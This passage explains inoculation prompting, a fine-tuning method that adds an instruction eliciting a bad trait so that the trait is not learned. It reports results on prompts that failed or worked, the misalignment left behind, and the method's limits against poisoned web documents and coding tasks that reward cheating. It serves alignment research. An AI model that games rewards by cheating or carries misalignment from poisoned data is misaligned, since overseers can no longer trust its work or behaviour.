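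Another paper from the same month with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), sketches a mathematical model of why this works. Training raises a trait until it reaches the level the training signal rewards. If the added instruction already brings the bad trait to that level, training has little left to change, and without the instruction the model behaves much as it did before training. The instruction should not also bring out the desired traits, or the model would fail to learn those too.

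This implies that the instruction has to bring out the bad behaviour in the model before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many of the prompts it tested failed to bring out either the narrow bad behaviour or broad misalignment, possibly because the original model refused to follow them. Telling the model to play a villainous adviser, the best of ten rephrasings, worked better. If larger models have stronger safety training and refuse more often, inoculation could get harder as models grow, though these tests did not compare sizes.

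Inoculation also leaves some misalignment behind. According to Evans, prompts that resemble the original bad data can still bring it out, as they can after dilution or corrective fine-tuning. He therefore thinks tests should cover a very wide range of situations, with a closer look wherever behaviour is even slightly worse.

The method also depends on knowing which data to inoculate. A developer who suspects that some coding tasks reward cheating can add the instruction to all of them, but cannot do this for 250 unidentified documents among billions of web pages.
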